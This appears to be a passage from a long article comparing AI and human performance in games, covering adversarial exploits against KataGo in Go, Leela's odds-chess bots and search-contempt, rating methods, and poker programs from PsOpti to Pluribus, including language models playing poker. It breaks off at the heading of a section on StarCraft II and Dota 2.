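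A match in July 2026 gives better evidence about ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first of three games against KataGo and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin had a head start of two stones, which the title of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, values the two stones at about 17 points. Shin won that game by 4.5 points. Without the head start, both wins become losses, by roughly 12 points in the second game and 5 in the third, although both sides would have played differently in an even game. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

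Shin won without capturing rings. He opened the second game with Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a long, known sequence, to leave less of the board open, and then tried to protect his lead. That sequence was once a weak spot of Go programs, but the team behind the adversary noted in 2023 that targeted countermeasures had stopped it from beating KataGo consistently. Shin, the best player in the world, needed two extra stones to win two games out of three, while Pelrine, an amateur, beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine. The programs were several years apart, so the comparison is only rough.

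### Is KataGo superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program is not superhuman if strong human players can beat it reliably. One commenter called this misleading, because people could carry out the strategy only after another program had used a lot of computing power to find it. Another described KataGo as "strongly superhuman unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness". The record in ordinary Go supports both commenters. Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to an AI in even games in 2016, Ke Jie lost 3–0 in 2017, and Shin needed his two-stone handicap nine years later.

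The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that if someone beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, after studying his games with an engine, nobody would say the engine had won. The author considered the source of a player's knowledge less important, writing that "it's the match score that matters most here". The first commenter thought it would be a borderline case if the player could query a simulation of Carlsen millions of times, as the adversary had done with KataGo. The author answered that nobody could memorise every winning line against Carlsen, so the player would still have to learn more general ideas from the engine and work out how to apply them in each new position.

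Both sides accept the results Gleave and colleagues describe, that such a system can surpass top professionals in typical situations and do worse than an amateur in certain others. They disagree about which opponents the word "superhuman" should cover. The objection about computing power applies to the first discovery of the weakness, but it is weaker once the method is public, since Pelrine needed only game records to learn it and others can now learn it from a video.

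The comparison with Carlsen also has a weak point. Another commenter would expect Carlsen to have an answer ready if he kept playing an opening after someone had refuted it. Tseng and colleagues point out that a human Go player who lost a ring of stones this way could learn the defence from a short explanation. But KataGo trained on such positions for more than a year, and new adversaries still beat it with rings of a slightly different shape.

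## Chess: engines that score better against people by playing objectively worse moves

The adversary that beats KataGo plays moves that would lose to a beginner. Some chess programs use a milder form of this strategy to beat strong human players. They choose moves that a perfect opponent would punish, because people often fail to punish them.

These programs play odds chess, in which the stronger side starts without a piece, such as a knight, a rook or the queen, a handicap intended to make the contest roughly even. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that before 2023, even the best engines giving odds could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 by FIDE, the international chess federation. A master is usually rated at least 2200 and a grandmaster above 2500.

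An engine normally chooses moves as if its opponent will play the best reply the engine can find. This is sensible in an even position, but a side that starts without its queen loses to perfect replies whatever it plays, so the engine picks the move that loses most slowly. That move may well exchange pieces, which makes the missing queen matter more.

Suppose an engine that is a rook down can play a solid move or set a trap. The solid move scores 20% against human opponents. The trap scores 90% if the opponent makes a natural-looking capture, but 5% if they find a quiet refutation. If the engine rates each move by the opponent's best reply, it rates the trap at 5% and plays the solid move. But if 70% of people would make the capture and the rest would find the refutation, the trap scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 5 = 64.5% on average.

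### Playing for mistakes

The Leela odds bots are versions of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source engine whose neural network estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss in each position. They play on Lichess against anyone who challenges them, and by December 2025 they had finished over a million games.

At first, the bots differed from ordinary Leela mainly in a setting called contempt, which Lc0 (2023) introduced in version 0.30. The network's estimates normally assume two equal players. Contempt adjusts these estimates for a difference in Elo rating, so the engine scores each position as if the opponent were weaker. This makes the engine favour complicated positions, where a weaker player has more chances to go wrong, over quiet ones. Lc0 gave the knight-odds bot a contempt of 450 in early 2024.

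Contempt can also backfire. In January 2023, an early version of Leela with contempt played Cheese, a much weaker engine, from the normal starting position. It gave away a piece and a pawn and lost. Engler (2023), in *Cheese*, explained that the engines' ratings were 660 points apart, and that because the gap was so large, Leela still estimated its winning chances at 80% after several unsound sacrifices. The developers then capped the gap at 420 points. According to Chessdom, the same thing happened against another weak engine, Drofa, but not against strong ones. H. G. Muller, another programmer in Engler's discussion, thought the method itself was wrong, arguing that contempt should make an engine avoid simplifying but still always prefer a bigger advantage to a smaller one, however weak the opponent.

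Leela has less to lose by playing objectively worse moves when it is already a queen down. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a Lichess blog post, shows the bot retreating a knight to a worse square to avoid an exchange, and choosing pawn structures that few people have played. According to the post, an opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish the retreat.

The second improvement was new networks. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the project trained one on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human play. From these games, the network could learn which positions such an opponent tends to misplay.

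### Freezing the opponent

The bots still had a problem with longer searches, which improved their play at first but made it worse beyond a certain point. A commenter on *some data from leelapieceodds*, a forum post with results from the bots' games, wrote that Leela "would refute its best ideas".

This happens because the search chooses the opponent's moves the same way it chooses the bot's. Each visit follows a line of play to a new position, which the network evaluates, and the result feeds into the average for every move along the line. At each turn, the search favours moves that have done well so far, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. The opponent's natural capture may look good after a few visits, but after thousands the search has found what is wrong with it and sends nearly all further visits to the refutation, so the imagined opponent becomes as strong as the bot.

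Joshi's search-contempt changes only how the engine searches the opponent's turns. On those turns, the search works normally until a position has had a fixed number of visits. It then freezes the proportions in which it has tried each reply, and on all later visits it picks replies at random in those proportions. If the limit is 10, and 7 of the first 10 visits went to the capture, later visits will choose the capture 70% of the time, however bad it turns out to be. The trap in the example above therefore keeps its value of 64.5%, whereas ordinary search would lower it towards 5%.

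Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Visits per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The bots' operators had to limit ordinary search to about 800 visits at queen odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Joshi reports that search-contempt gained the bots about 150 Elo points against people online.

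The frozen replies come from a short search by Leela, not from human games. The method therefore relies on people making roughly the same mistakes as Leela does in a short search, and the gain against people suggests that they often do. The Go adversary similarly took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network, but it had an exact copy of its opponent, while Leela's short search only roughly approximates a human opponent.

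Joshi also had both sides play this way from the normal starting position. With a limit too high to ever apply, most games were draws. With a limit of 5 to 8 visits, decisive games were about as common as draws, and with a limit of 1 they were more than 2.5 times as common. Each side chose moves that are good against a weak opponent but can be objectively bad, and the other side was strong enough to profit from some of them.

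### Results against people

In March 2024, when the bots still relied on contempt alone, Grandmaster David Navara beat the knight-odds bot 7–3 at fast time limits. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, reports that Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 of the bot's games by hand. He settled on five rules, including exchanging queens when possible and keeping positions simple and quiet. He won the first two games so easily that he gave himself less time for the later ones.

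In an unofficial match with 15 minutes per player and 10 seconds added per move, the new network gave Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman knight odds and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. The previous best engine result against grandmasters under these conditions was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. Grandmasters could still win with more time. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) records a close victory for Benjamin.

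Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 to the knight-odds bot in 2025. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he then lost 9.5–4.5 to the rook-odds bot over 14 games, with 3 minutes per player plus 2 seconds a move. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the bots on his home computers.

Pablo Restrepo, a much weaker player rated 2082 on Lichess, got a better score by not trying to win. He posted three games in the same discussion, all draws against the rook-odds bot at the same time limit. He started each game a rook ahead and locked the pawns together. In two of the games, he then moved his king back and forth between two squares for dozens of moves while the bot failed to break through. He chose which games to post, so three draws are weak evidence that he would keep scoring 50%, but other players have also found the bots easy to draw against.

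Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports on a tournament held on 29 November 2025, in which 19 strong players faced the bots at the Jerusalem chess club. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single computer. At rook odds, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. It also won both games at knight odds, one against the highest-rated player there, and broke even over five games in which it started without either knight.

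In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game blitz match in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. With 3 minutes per player and no added time, the bot scored over 86% in its first 300 games. Kaufman then added a second per move. According to Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest grandmasters to try, won the prize. He lost on his first day but finished with a total score of 20–14. Xiong said many earlier bullet games against the queen-odds bot had helped.

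Xiong and Navara both did better after getting to know the bots. Leela, by contrast, trained against a model of average human play and does not adapt to individuals, although it could in principle do so by studying their past games, according to *some data from leelapieceodds*.

### One bot, several ratings

A player's performance rating is the rating at which the Elo formula predicts the player's actual score against the opponents faced. The rook-odds bot's performance rating varies by hundreds of points.

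| Opponents of the rook-odds bot | Time per player | Wins–draws–losses | Average opponent | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 3 min + 2 s | 39–11–9 | 2714 | 2909 |
| Jerusalem, all players | 90 min + 30 s | 18–8–5 | 2166 | 2321 |
| Jerusalem, titled players | 90 min + 30 s | 9–5–3 | about 2290 | 2417 |
| Jerusalem, untitled players | 90 min + 30 s | 9–3–2 | about 2020 | about 2210 |

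The figures marked "about" follow from the others by subtraction.

Much of the gap between 2909 and 2321 comes from the time limits. Extra time helps people find the refutations, while the bot plays quickly regardless. In early 2024, the knight-odds bot performed at about 2630 in rapid games and 2700 in blitz. In bullet games, with a minute per player, it had 178 wins, 2 draws and no losses. The tournament report puts the difference between human play in blitz and in classical chess at about 600 points, above the usual estimate of 500.

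But the fields also differed by about 550 points, and the bot's performance seems to rise with the strength of its opponents, which the report calls normal for the bots. Leela is set up for an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so when the opening goes badly it often allows a draw by repetition. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose. With only 14 to 17 games in each group, chance could explain much of the difference within Jerusalem, but some of the 600 points may come from the strength of the opposition rather than the time control.

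Kaufman calculated four performance ratings for the queen-for-knight bot from the same games: 2614 using its opponents' FIDE classical ratings, 2582 using their FIDE blitz ratings, 2860 using their Lichess blitz ratings and 3036 using their Chess.com blitz ratings. The 2614 figure does not mean that the bot would play at that level in classical chess. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), a veteran chess programmer objected that blitz proves little because people make so many simple blunders in it. Kaufman replied that the bot's rating would indeed be several hundred points lower with long time limits.

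### Scoring the moves

If results depend this much on the opponent and the clock, an alternative is to rate the moves themselves. Regan and Haworth (2011) did this for human tournament games in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, using the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position, because they wanted a standard independent of the pool of players.

Their model gives each move a weight that depends on how much worse it is than the best move. If the difference is δ, the weight is

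y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

where s and c describe the player. A smaller s means that the player notices smaller differences, and a larger c means that the player avoids bad moves more consistently. The probability of choosing the move is then p₀^(1/y), where p₀ is the probability of choosing the best move, set so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

The fitted s falls from 0.168 for players rated 1600 to 0.080 for players rated 2700, while c rises from 0.436 to 0.513. If a balanced position offered only two moves, one worse by about 0.65 of a pawn, these values imply that a 2700 player would find the better move 86% of the time and a 1600 player 75%. In the actual games, the 2700 players chose Rybka's first choice in 56% of positions and the 1600 players in 43%. The fitted values for a given rating were nearly the same in the late 1970s as in 2006–2009, which is good evidence against the common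 belief that chess ratings have inflated.

This approach would work poorly for the odds bots. Regan and Haworth excluded positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead, which would rule out most of a queen-odds game. More importantly, the engine evaluates each move by what would follow against an opponent like itself, so it would give Leela's traps lower scores even when they win.

*Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) makes this criticism of engine-based measures in general. Ismail's own score combines the size of a player's mistakes with the result of the game, so it rewards risky moves that succeed. Over elite tournaments and championship matches, Bobby Fischer lost an expected 0.75 points per game through mistakes and Magnus Carlsen lost 0.66, yet both had the same overall score of 157. Ismail takes this as a sign that Fischer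 provoked more errors. But he did not adjust the grandmasters' scores for the strength of their opponents, so Fischer's opponents may have made more errors on their own.

In Jerusalem, every player who beat the bot had a Lichess accuracy of at least 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. Lichess calculates accuracy from how much each move reduces the player's estimated chance of winning. By its formula, a mistake that loses one pawn lowers that chance by about 9 percentage points in an even position, but by only 5 for a player five pawns ahead. A player who starts with an extra rook can therefore make several mistakes and still get a high accuracy. The bot wins by letting these mistakes add up until the game is close.

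*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports a related problem in ordinary chess, where positions that engines call equal reliably give one side better results between people.

### Weakened engines and human mistakes

A weakened engine and a person can have the same rating and still make different mistakes. The engine Stockfish has a setting that makes it sometimes play a lower-ranked move, so it calculates better than any human for several moves and then makes an error no human would make.

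Maia, a program from 2020, imitates human players, including their mistakes. Its developers trained nine networks, one for each skill level, on 12 million Lichess games each. Each network predicts the move a person at its level would play, and plays it without searching ahead.

For *Turing Tests in Chess* (Eisma, Koerts and de Winter, 2024), 24 people each played eight blitz games and said after each one whether they thought the opponent was human. All opponents took 10 seconds per move. The participants judged the real human to be human in 34 of 48 games, Maia in 33, weakened Stockfish in 18 and full-strength Stockfish in 12. They used words like "strange" and "weird" most often while playing against weakened Stockfish.

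The opponents' strength may have influenced these judgements. Maia and the human were both rated around 1100 and the participants averaged about 1560, whereas weakened Stockfish was slightly stronger than the participants. Some participants may have assumed that a stronger opponent was a machine. They also disagreed about blunders, which some took as proof of a human and others as a sign of an engine on a low setting.

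*Otter* (2026) notes that Maia also predicts human moves better than weakened engines do. Otter predicts them even better because it uses the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock. So two people with the same rating may make different mistakes in the same position, depending on how they reached it and how hurried they are.

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) compared an engine set to a rating of 1500 with Lichess players rated 1500–1520. Starting from the same advantage, the engine scored about 0.08 points per game more than the people, and the gap was somewhat wider for large advantages late in the game. This fits the idea that people make more errors under time pressure. But the engine's ratings and Lichess's are on different scales, so the engine may just have been stronger.

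Putting people and engines on one rating scale would take many games between them, and matches without a handicap have been too one-sided to be interesting for over 20 years. Odds games, where the stronger side starts with a handicap, could in principle connect the two scales, but only if a handicap were worth the same against people as against engines.

Leela's odds bots probably do less well against engines than against equally strong people, but nobody seems to have published a table of their results against rated engines, so the evidence consists of remarks by people who have run tests. Blass (2025), in *I wonder what is the CCRL rating of the leela odd bots*, guessed that Wasp 4.5, rated 3282 on an engine list, would usually beat them even at knight odds. Kaufman agreed that Wasp was too strong. He said the bots do less well against traditional engines than against people of equal strength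 in normal chess, though still better than Stockfish or ordinary Leela would do at the same odds. He saw little difference between playing people and playing bots that had learned from human games. If he is right, opponents of equal strength can get different results against the odds bots because they make different kinds of mistakes.

### Two unbeatable players

Even perfect players could get very different ratings. Chess is a finite game, so every position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play by both sides. Suppose the starting position is a draw, as most experts believe, and two players know the true value of every position. Neither ever makes a move that worsens its result, so no opponent can beat either one.

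Whenever several moves keep the draw, the first player chooses the one after which people are most likely to go wrong. The second offers a draw at once and, if the opponent declines, steers towards positions with few chances to make a mistake.

Suppose both players join a club where everyone else is rated 1500. If the trap-setter scores 99%, its rating will settle near 2300. If the other members accept the second player's draws, it will score 50% and be rated 1500. In a club of beginners rated 800, the second player would be rated 800. With ratings of 2300 and 1500, the Elo formula predicts that the trap-setter would score 99% against the second player, but they would draw every game.

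The example still holds if chess turns out to be a win for White, provided that the second player resigns whenever its position is lost. It would then win every game as White and resign every game as Black, again scoring 50%.

Both players have an exploitability of zero, and their ratings differ only because they get different results against opponents who make mistakes. A real program for Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board, has a milder form of the drawing player's problem. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) acknowledges that the program may do worse against weak players than one designed to exploit them.

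The Leela odds bots resemble both players in some ways. They set traps for as long as an opponent keeps playing, but a cautious opponent can often get a draw by repeating moves early.

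## Poker: strategies that cannot be exploited and strategies that adapt

The trap-setting chess player in the previous section never makes a move that a perfect opponent could punish, so it beats weak players without risk. In rock-paper-scissors, exploiting a weak player carries a risk. Always playing paper earns 0.25 points a round against the rock-heavy player from the first section, while the equilibrium mix earns nothing. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, always playing paper loses a point every round, while the equilibrium mix still breaks even. The better strategy depends on the opponent and how quickly the opponent changes.

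Poker lies between these two games. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, distinguish two kinds of mistake. The first is choosing an action that an equilibrium strategy would never choose in that situation, which loses money even if the opponent doesn't adjust. The second is choosing among the right actions in the wrong proportions, as the rock-heavy player above does. This loses no money against a fixed equilibrium strategy, and only an opponent who adjusts to it can profit. An equilibrium strategy therefore wins money from careless players, but usually less than a strategy fitted to them would.

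The programs below all play Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, up to five shared cards appear face up in stages, and the players bet at each stage. A player can fold and give up the pot, match the other's bet, or raise it. Limit hold'em fixes the size of each bet, while no-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their chips. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and this section gives results in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). In a two-player game, someone who folds every hand loses 75 bb/100. Professionals consider 5 bb/100 a sizeable win rate.

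### PsOpti and Gautam Rao

In the early 2000s, researchers at the University of Alberta built PsOpti, a family of programs for two-player limit hold'em. They grouped hands of similar strength, computed an equilibrium for the resulting, much smaller game, and used it to play the full game. PsOpti kept no record of how its opponents played. Yet one experienced player who lost a 1,000-hand match said the bot had worked out how to beat him.

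Gautam Rao, one of the most successful online players of the time, played 7,030 hands against the version called PsOpti1. After about 3,700 hands he was 200 big blinds behind and stopped to reassess. His aggressive style worked against people because they folded under pressure, but PsOpti1 kept calling with hands as weak as a queen high. Rao became less aggressive and won about 600 big blinds over the next 1,100 hands, though he credited part of this to good cards. He could also test the program methodically because it would never exploit predictable play.

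Rao finished ahead by 4.8 bb/100. The result of a single hand in this game typically varies by about 6 big blinds either way, so the standard error over 7,030 hands is about 7 bb/100. The match shows a person adapting to a fixed program, but it doesn't establish which was better.

### Two ways to rank the same bots

The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran until 2018, used two scoring rules. The total-winnings rule ranked bots by how much they won from the whole field. Under the elimination rule, the organisers removed the bot with the lowest total, recalculated the totals without it, and repeated this until one bot remained.

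PsOpti's developers had earlier played eight limit poker programs against one another, and the outcomes show how much the two rules' results can differ. Among the eight, Aadapti learned its opponents' habits during play. Poki was an older Alberta program, and Anti-Poki was a set of rules written to beat it. Always Call and Always Raise ignored their cards.

| Program | Average winnings (bb/100) | Rank by total winnings | Rank by elimination |
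|---|---|---|---|
| Aadapti | 53.1 | 1 | 4 |
| PsOpti1 | 25.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Poki | 25.6 | 3 | 6 |
| PsOpti2 | 14.6 | 4 | 2 |
| PsOpti0 | 9.6 | 5 | 3 |
| Anti-Poki | 7.8 | 6 | 5 |
| Always Call | −43.6 | 7 | 7 |
| Always Raise | −93.0 | 8 | 8 |

PsOpti1 beat all seven of its opponents. Aadapti lost to all three versions of PsOpti, but it won 262 bb/100 against Always Raise, while PsOpti1 won 64. Scoring by total winnings rewards a program for taking as much as possible from weak opponents. Scoring by elimination removes those opponents early, along with the profits Aadapti made from them.

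PsOpti1 and Poki have almost the same average, but Poki made all its profit from the two programs that ignored their cards. It broke even or lost against every other opponent. Without those two programs, PsOpti1 would average +12.7 bb/100 and Poki −20.6.

### Matches against professionals

The table gives standard errors where the results allow them. Those for Claudico and Libratus are estimates based on each result's significance level, and the one for DeepStack is an upper limit.

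| Program | Game | Hands | Program's result (bb/100) | Program's strategy during the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti1 | Limit | 7,030 | −4.8 ± 7 | Fixed |
| Polaris, 2007 | Limit | Four 500-hand duplicate matches | Won 1, tied 1, lost 2 | Switched between prepared strategies |
| Polaris, 2008 | Limit | Six matches | Won 3, tied 1, lost 2 | Switched between prepared strategies |
| Claudico, 2015 | No-limit | 80,000 | −9.2 ± 5 | Fixed |
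| DeepStack, 2016 | No-limit | 44,852 | +49.2 ± 12 | Fixed |
| Libratus, 2017 | No-limit | 120,000 | +14.7 ± 4 | Repaired overnight |
| Pluribus, 2019 | No-limit, six players | 10,000 | +4.8 ± 2.5 | Fixed |

Polaris, also from Alberta, had several strategies. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an overview of AI progress, the program compared their results after every hand and chose the best. In a duplicate match, the same cards are dealt twice with the seats reversed, which removes some of the luck. Even so, three wins and two losses are weak evidence that the 2008 version was better than the professionals.

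Cepheus, which the Alberta group completed in 2015, plays two-player limit hold'em so close to equilibrium that even a perfect opponent would win less than 0.1 bb/100 from it, so it did not need a match to prove its strength. With the usual variation between hands, that opponent would need more than 100 million hands to show the advantage. The strategy takes up 11 terabytes and took over 900 processor-years to compute, according to Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. But Cepheus doesn't adapt, so a good professional might win more than it does against weak players, as Aadapti did.

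No-limit hold'em was harder because players can bet so many amounts. Claudico, built at Carnegie Mellon University, had a computed strategy for only some bet sizes and treated every other bet as one of the two nearest sizes, chosen at random. For example, it would treat a bet of 100 into a pot of 500 as no bet one time in six, and otherwise as a bet of a quarter of the pot.

*My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015), an account by one of Claudico's developers, describes what could go wrong. In one hand, a professional raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in Claudico's strategy. The program had a 3% chance of treating this as a call, and it did. It then looked up its moves for a much smaller pot and eventually folded a good hand after putting in about three quarters of its chips. Claudico's four opponents, all top specialists in the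 two-player game, won by 9.16 bb/100. Ganzfried reports that this was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

DeepStack avoids these translation errors by computing a new strategy at every decision, starting from the actual cards and bets. During each hand, it keeps two lists (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, *DeepStack*, 2017). One gives the probability of each pair of cards it could be holding, given how it has played so far. The other puts an upper limit on what the opponent should be able to win with each possible pair. DeepStack uses these lists to solve for a strategy a few actions ahead, and a neural network estimates the value of whatever comes later. The resulting strategy includes random choices but does not depend on who the opponent is.

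DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries. Moravčík and colleagues corrected the result for luck by subtracting the estimated effects of the cards and of DeepStack's random choices. DeepStack's corrected winning margin was 48.6 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error below 2.5. Eleven of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands each had agreed to play, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a significant margin. Playing 3,000 hands gave them enough time to study a fixed opponent, but only the top three earned prize money, so players who fell behind had little reason to keep looking for weaknesses.

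Libratus, Claudico's successor, won by a smaller margin than DeepStack, but it played four specialists in the two-player game, so the margins don't show that DeepStack was the stronger program. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that Libratus's 120,000 hands were enough for a statistically significant result, whereas Claudico's 80,000 gave only a borderline one.

Both sides adapted during the Libratus match. The professionals compared notes in the evenings and looked for bet sizes that the program handled badly. Overnight, a supercomputer picked out bets that they had made often in the early betting rounds and that were far from any size in Libratus's prepared strategy. It then computed near-equilibrium replies and added them to the strategy, so a weakness that the professionals found one day could be gone the next. The humans' play determined which gaps the program filled,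 but the new replies were not aimed at the humans' habits. Libratus could therefore improve during the match without opening new weaknesses, unlike a rock-paper-scissors player who switches to always playing paper.

### How much a targeted opponent could win

Beating professionals doesn't show how much a poker bot could lose to an opponent prepared specifically for it. Lisý and Bowling built a test for this called local best response. It requires the bot's full strategy, meaning how likely the bot is to take each action with each hand. The test starts by treating all the hands the bot could hold as equally likely. After each of the bot's actions, it multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the bot would have taken that action with that hand. It then makes the move with the highest expected winnings, on the crude assumption that there will be no more betting. Because this is a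 legal way to play, a perfect opponent would win at least as much.

Lisý and Bowling tested two of the top three no-limit bots from the 2016 competition. Slumbot had come second, losing to the winner by 1.2 ± 1.0 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), and Act1 had come third, losing to the other two by an average of 1.7 ± 1.4. Against local best response, a method for exploiting a bot's strategy, Slumbot lost 402 bb/100 and Act1 lost 330. Both would have lost far less by folding every hand. Slumbot also lost more than Act1, although it had beaten Act1 in the competition. Lisý and Bowling did not test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, but expected it to be highly exploitable too.

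Most of these losses came from how the bots grouped similar hands. Local best response won nearly as much with a few ordinary bet sizes as with more than 50 unusual ones. The leading bots all grouped hands this way, and none searched for the others' errors. Their close results against each other were therefore little evidence about the weakness, just as ratings among KataGo networks would not reveal a blind spot they all share.

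Top professionals won only 9 bb/100 from Claudico, a program of the same general type. The comparison is rough because Lisý and Bowling did not test Claudico, but such a gap makes sense. The test reads the bot's probabilities directly and updates them for over a thousand possible hands after every action, which no person can do at the table. In Go, by contrast, an amateur could learn from game records how to capture rings.

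DeepStack did much better, and local best response lost over 35 bb/100 to it. The test can miss weaknesses, so this doesn't prove that DeepStack had none. In one experiment, local best response lost 54 bb/100 to a bot that a full best response could beat by 9 bb/100.

### A compromise between safety and profit

A player may want to exploit what they have seen of an opponent's play without risking too much if the opponent changes strategy. The Alberta group developed a method for this called restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent will follow the expected strategy with probability p and will otherwise play whatever hurts the player most, then computes the best strategy under that assumption. Setting p to 0 gives an equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives the most profitable reply to the expected strategy.

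In rock-paper-scissors, with the rock-heavy player as the expected opponent, the method has three possible answers.

| Probability p | Best strategy | Points per round against the rock-heavy player | Points per round against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | A third each | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper two thirds, rock one third | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |

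The mix of paper and rock earns two thirds of the profit from always playing paper while risking only a third as much. In poker, a player has to infer the opponent's expected strategy from past hands, so the choice of p should depend on how many hands there are and how likely the opponent is to change. An opponent who suspects they are being watched might also play badly on purpose for a while.

An honours thesis by Li (2026) tries a related idea with a language model agent that shifts between equilibrium-style and exploitative play as it learns about its opponent. The agent did not beat Slumbot, but it won substantially more than Slumbot did against opponents whose play was clearly far from equilibrium. Aadapti and PsOpti1 showed the same pattern two decades earlier.

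### More than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistakes cannot hurt a player who follows an equilibrium strategy, because whatever the opponent loses goes to that player. With three players, one opponent's mistake can benefit the other opponent instead.

Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a point. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and break even on average. But if two of them always choose heads, even without having agreed to, a third who keeps choosing at random will differ from them half the time and lose an average of one point per round. A player who noticed the pattern would choose heads too and lose nothing.

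A game can also have several incompatible equilibria. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium in this game, and so is everyone choosing tails. A player who follows the heads equilibrium while the other two follow the tails equilibrium loses two points every round.

Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, played six-player no-limit hold'em, so it could not rely on the two-player guarantee. It learned by playing against copies of itself and searched a limited number of moves ahead during the game, but did not adapt to particular opponents. The evidence for its strength is its result against professionals, which was a little under two standard errors above zero. That result may not hold against players who behave very differently.

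### Language models

General-purpose language models also play poker, though most have no computed strategy to follow. Researchers have tested them against a fixed program that plays close to equilibrium and against each other.

Provost and colleagues had 14 models play 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, their company's own program. Every model lost. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 ± 3 big blinds per 100 hands, while the much older GPT-4 lost 136, more than it would have lost by folding every hand. The models lost partly because they failed to keep track of the cards. Even GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit.

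GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so playing against it reveals only the first of the two kinds of mistake described at the start of this section. When an opponent raised before the shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands. Anyone who noticed this could fold whenever it reraised. Provost and colleagues conclude that the models are probably highly exploitable, and that their losses to GTO Wizard AI do not measure how exploitable they are.

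The same limit applies to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), which gave models detailed advice from expert players. At each decision, the software describes the situation, selects the relevant advice and limits the model to a few reasonable actions. This cut GPT-5.5's loss to GTO Wizard AI from 13.2 ± 2.5 to 5.7 ± 2.1 bb/100. The advice without a language model also lost 13.2, so the combination did better than either part alone. Slumbot had earlier lost to GTO Wizard AI by more, 19.4 ± 4.1, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence that their agents outperform Slumbot. But the agents never played Slumbot, and doing better against a shared opponent does not guarantee a win in a direct match.

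In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten language models played each other, with 180,000 hands per model. Each match had 100 hands, and the models could see every earlier hand in it, including both players' private cards. Their instructions were to play an equilibrium strategy by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits.

GPT-5.2 came first with 46.6 bb/100 and won most of its matches against each of the other nine models. Among the rest, winnings did not always reflect records against individual opponents. Grok 4 came third with 27.1 bb/100 but had a winning record against only three opponents. Much of its profit came from lopsided contests, such as the one with last-placed GPT-5 mini, where it won 90% of matches. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 bb/100 overall but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, which finished two places higher. These results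 don't show how much the models adapted, because models with fixed but different styles could also have produced them.

In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) extended the same project to 28 models at poker and rated them by matches won, ignoring the size of each win. GPT-6 Astra led with an Elo rating of 439, and GPT-5.2 had fallen to ninth with 363. With that gap, Astra would be expected to score about 61% in matches against GPT-5.2. The poker results stop on 8 October and don't include newer models such as Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-5.2 also did well with more players, coming first among 17 models at a ten-seat table in Vals AI's *Poker Agent*.

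None of these experiments included a human player. On the scale used by Plomecka and colleagues, zero is the rating of the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a rating of 439 cannot be compared with a professional's. The full title of *PokerSkill* includes the words "Expert-Level Poker", but its agent's loss of 5.7 bb/100 to a fixed program would support that description only if human experts lost about as much to the same program. Even then, the agent and the experts might fare differently against an opponent who had time to study them.

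## StarCraft II and Dota 2: results before and after opponents adapt

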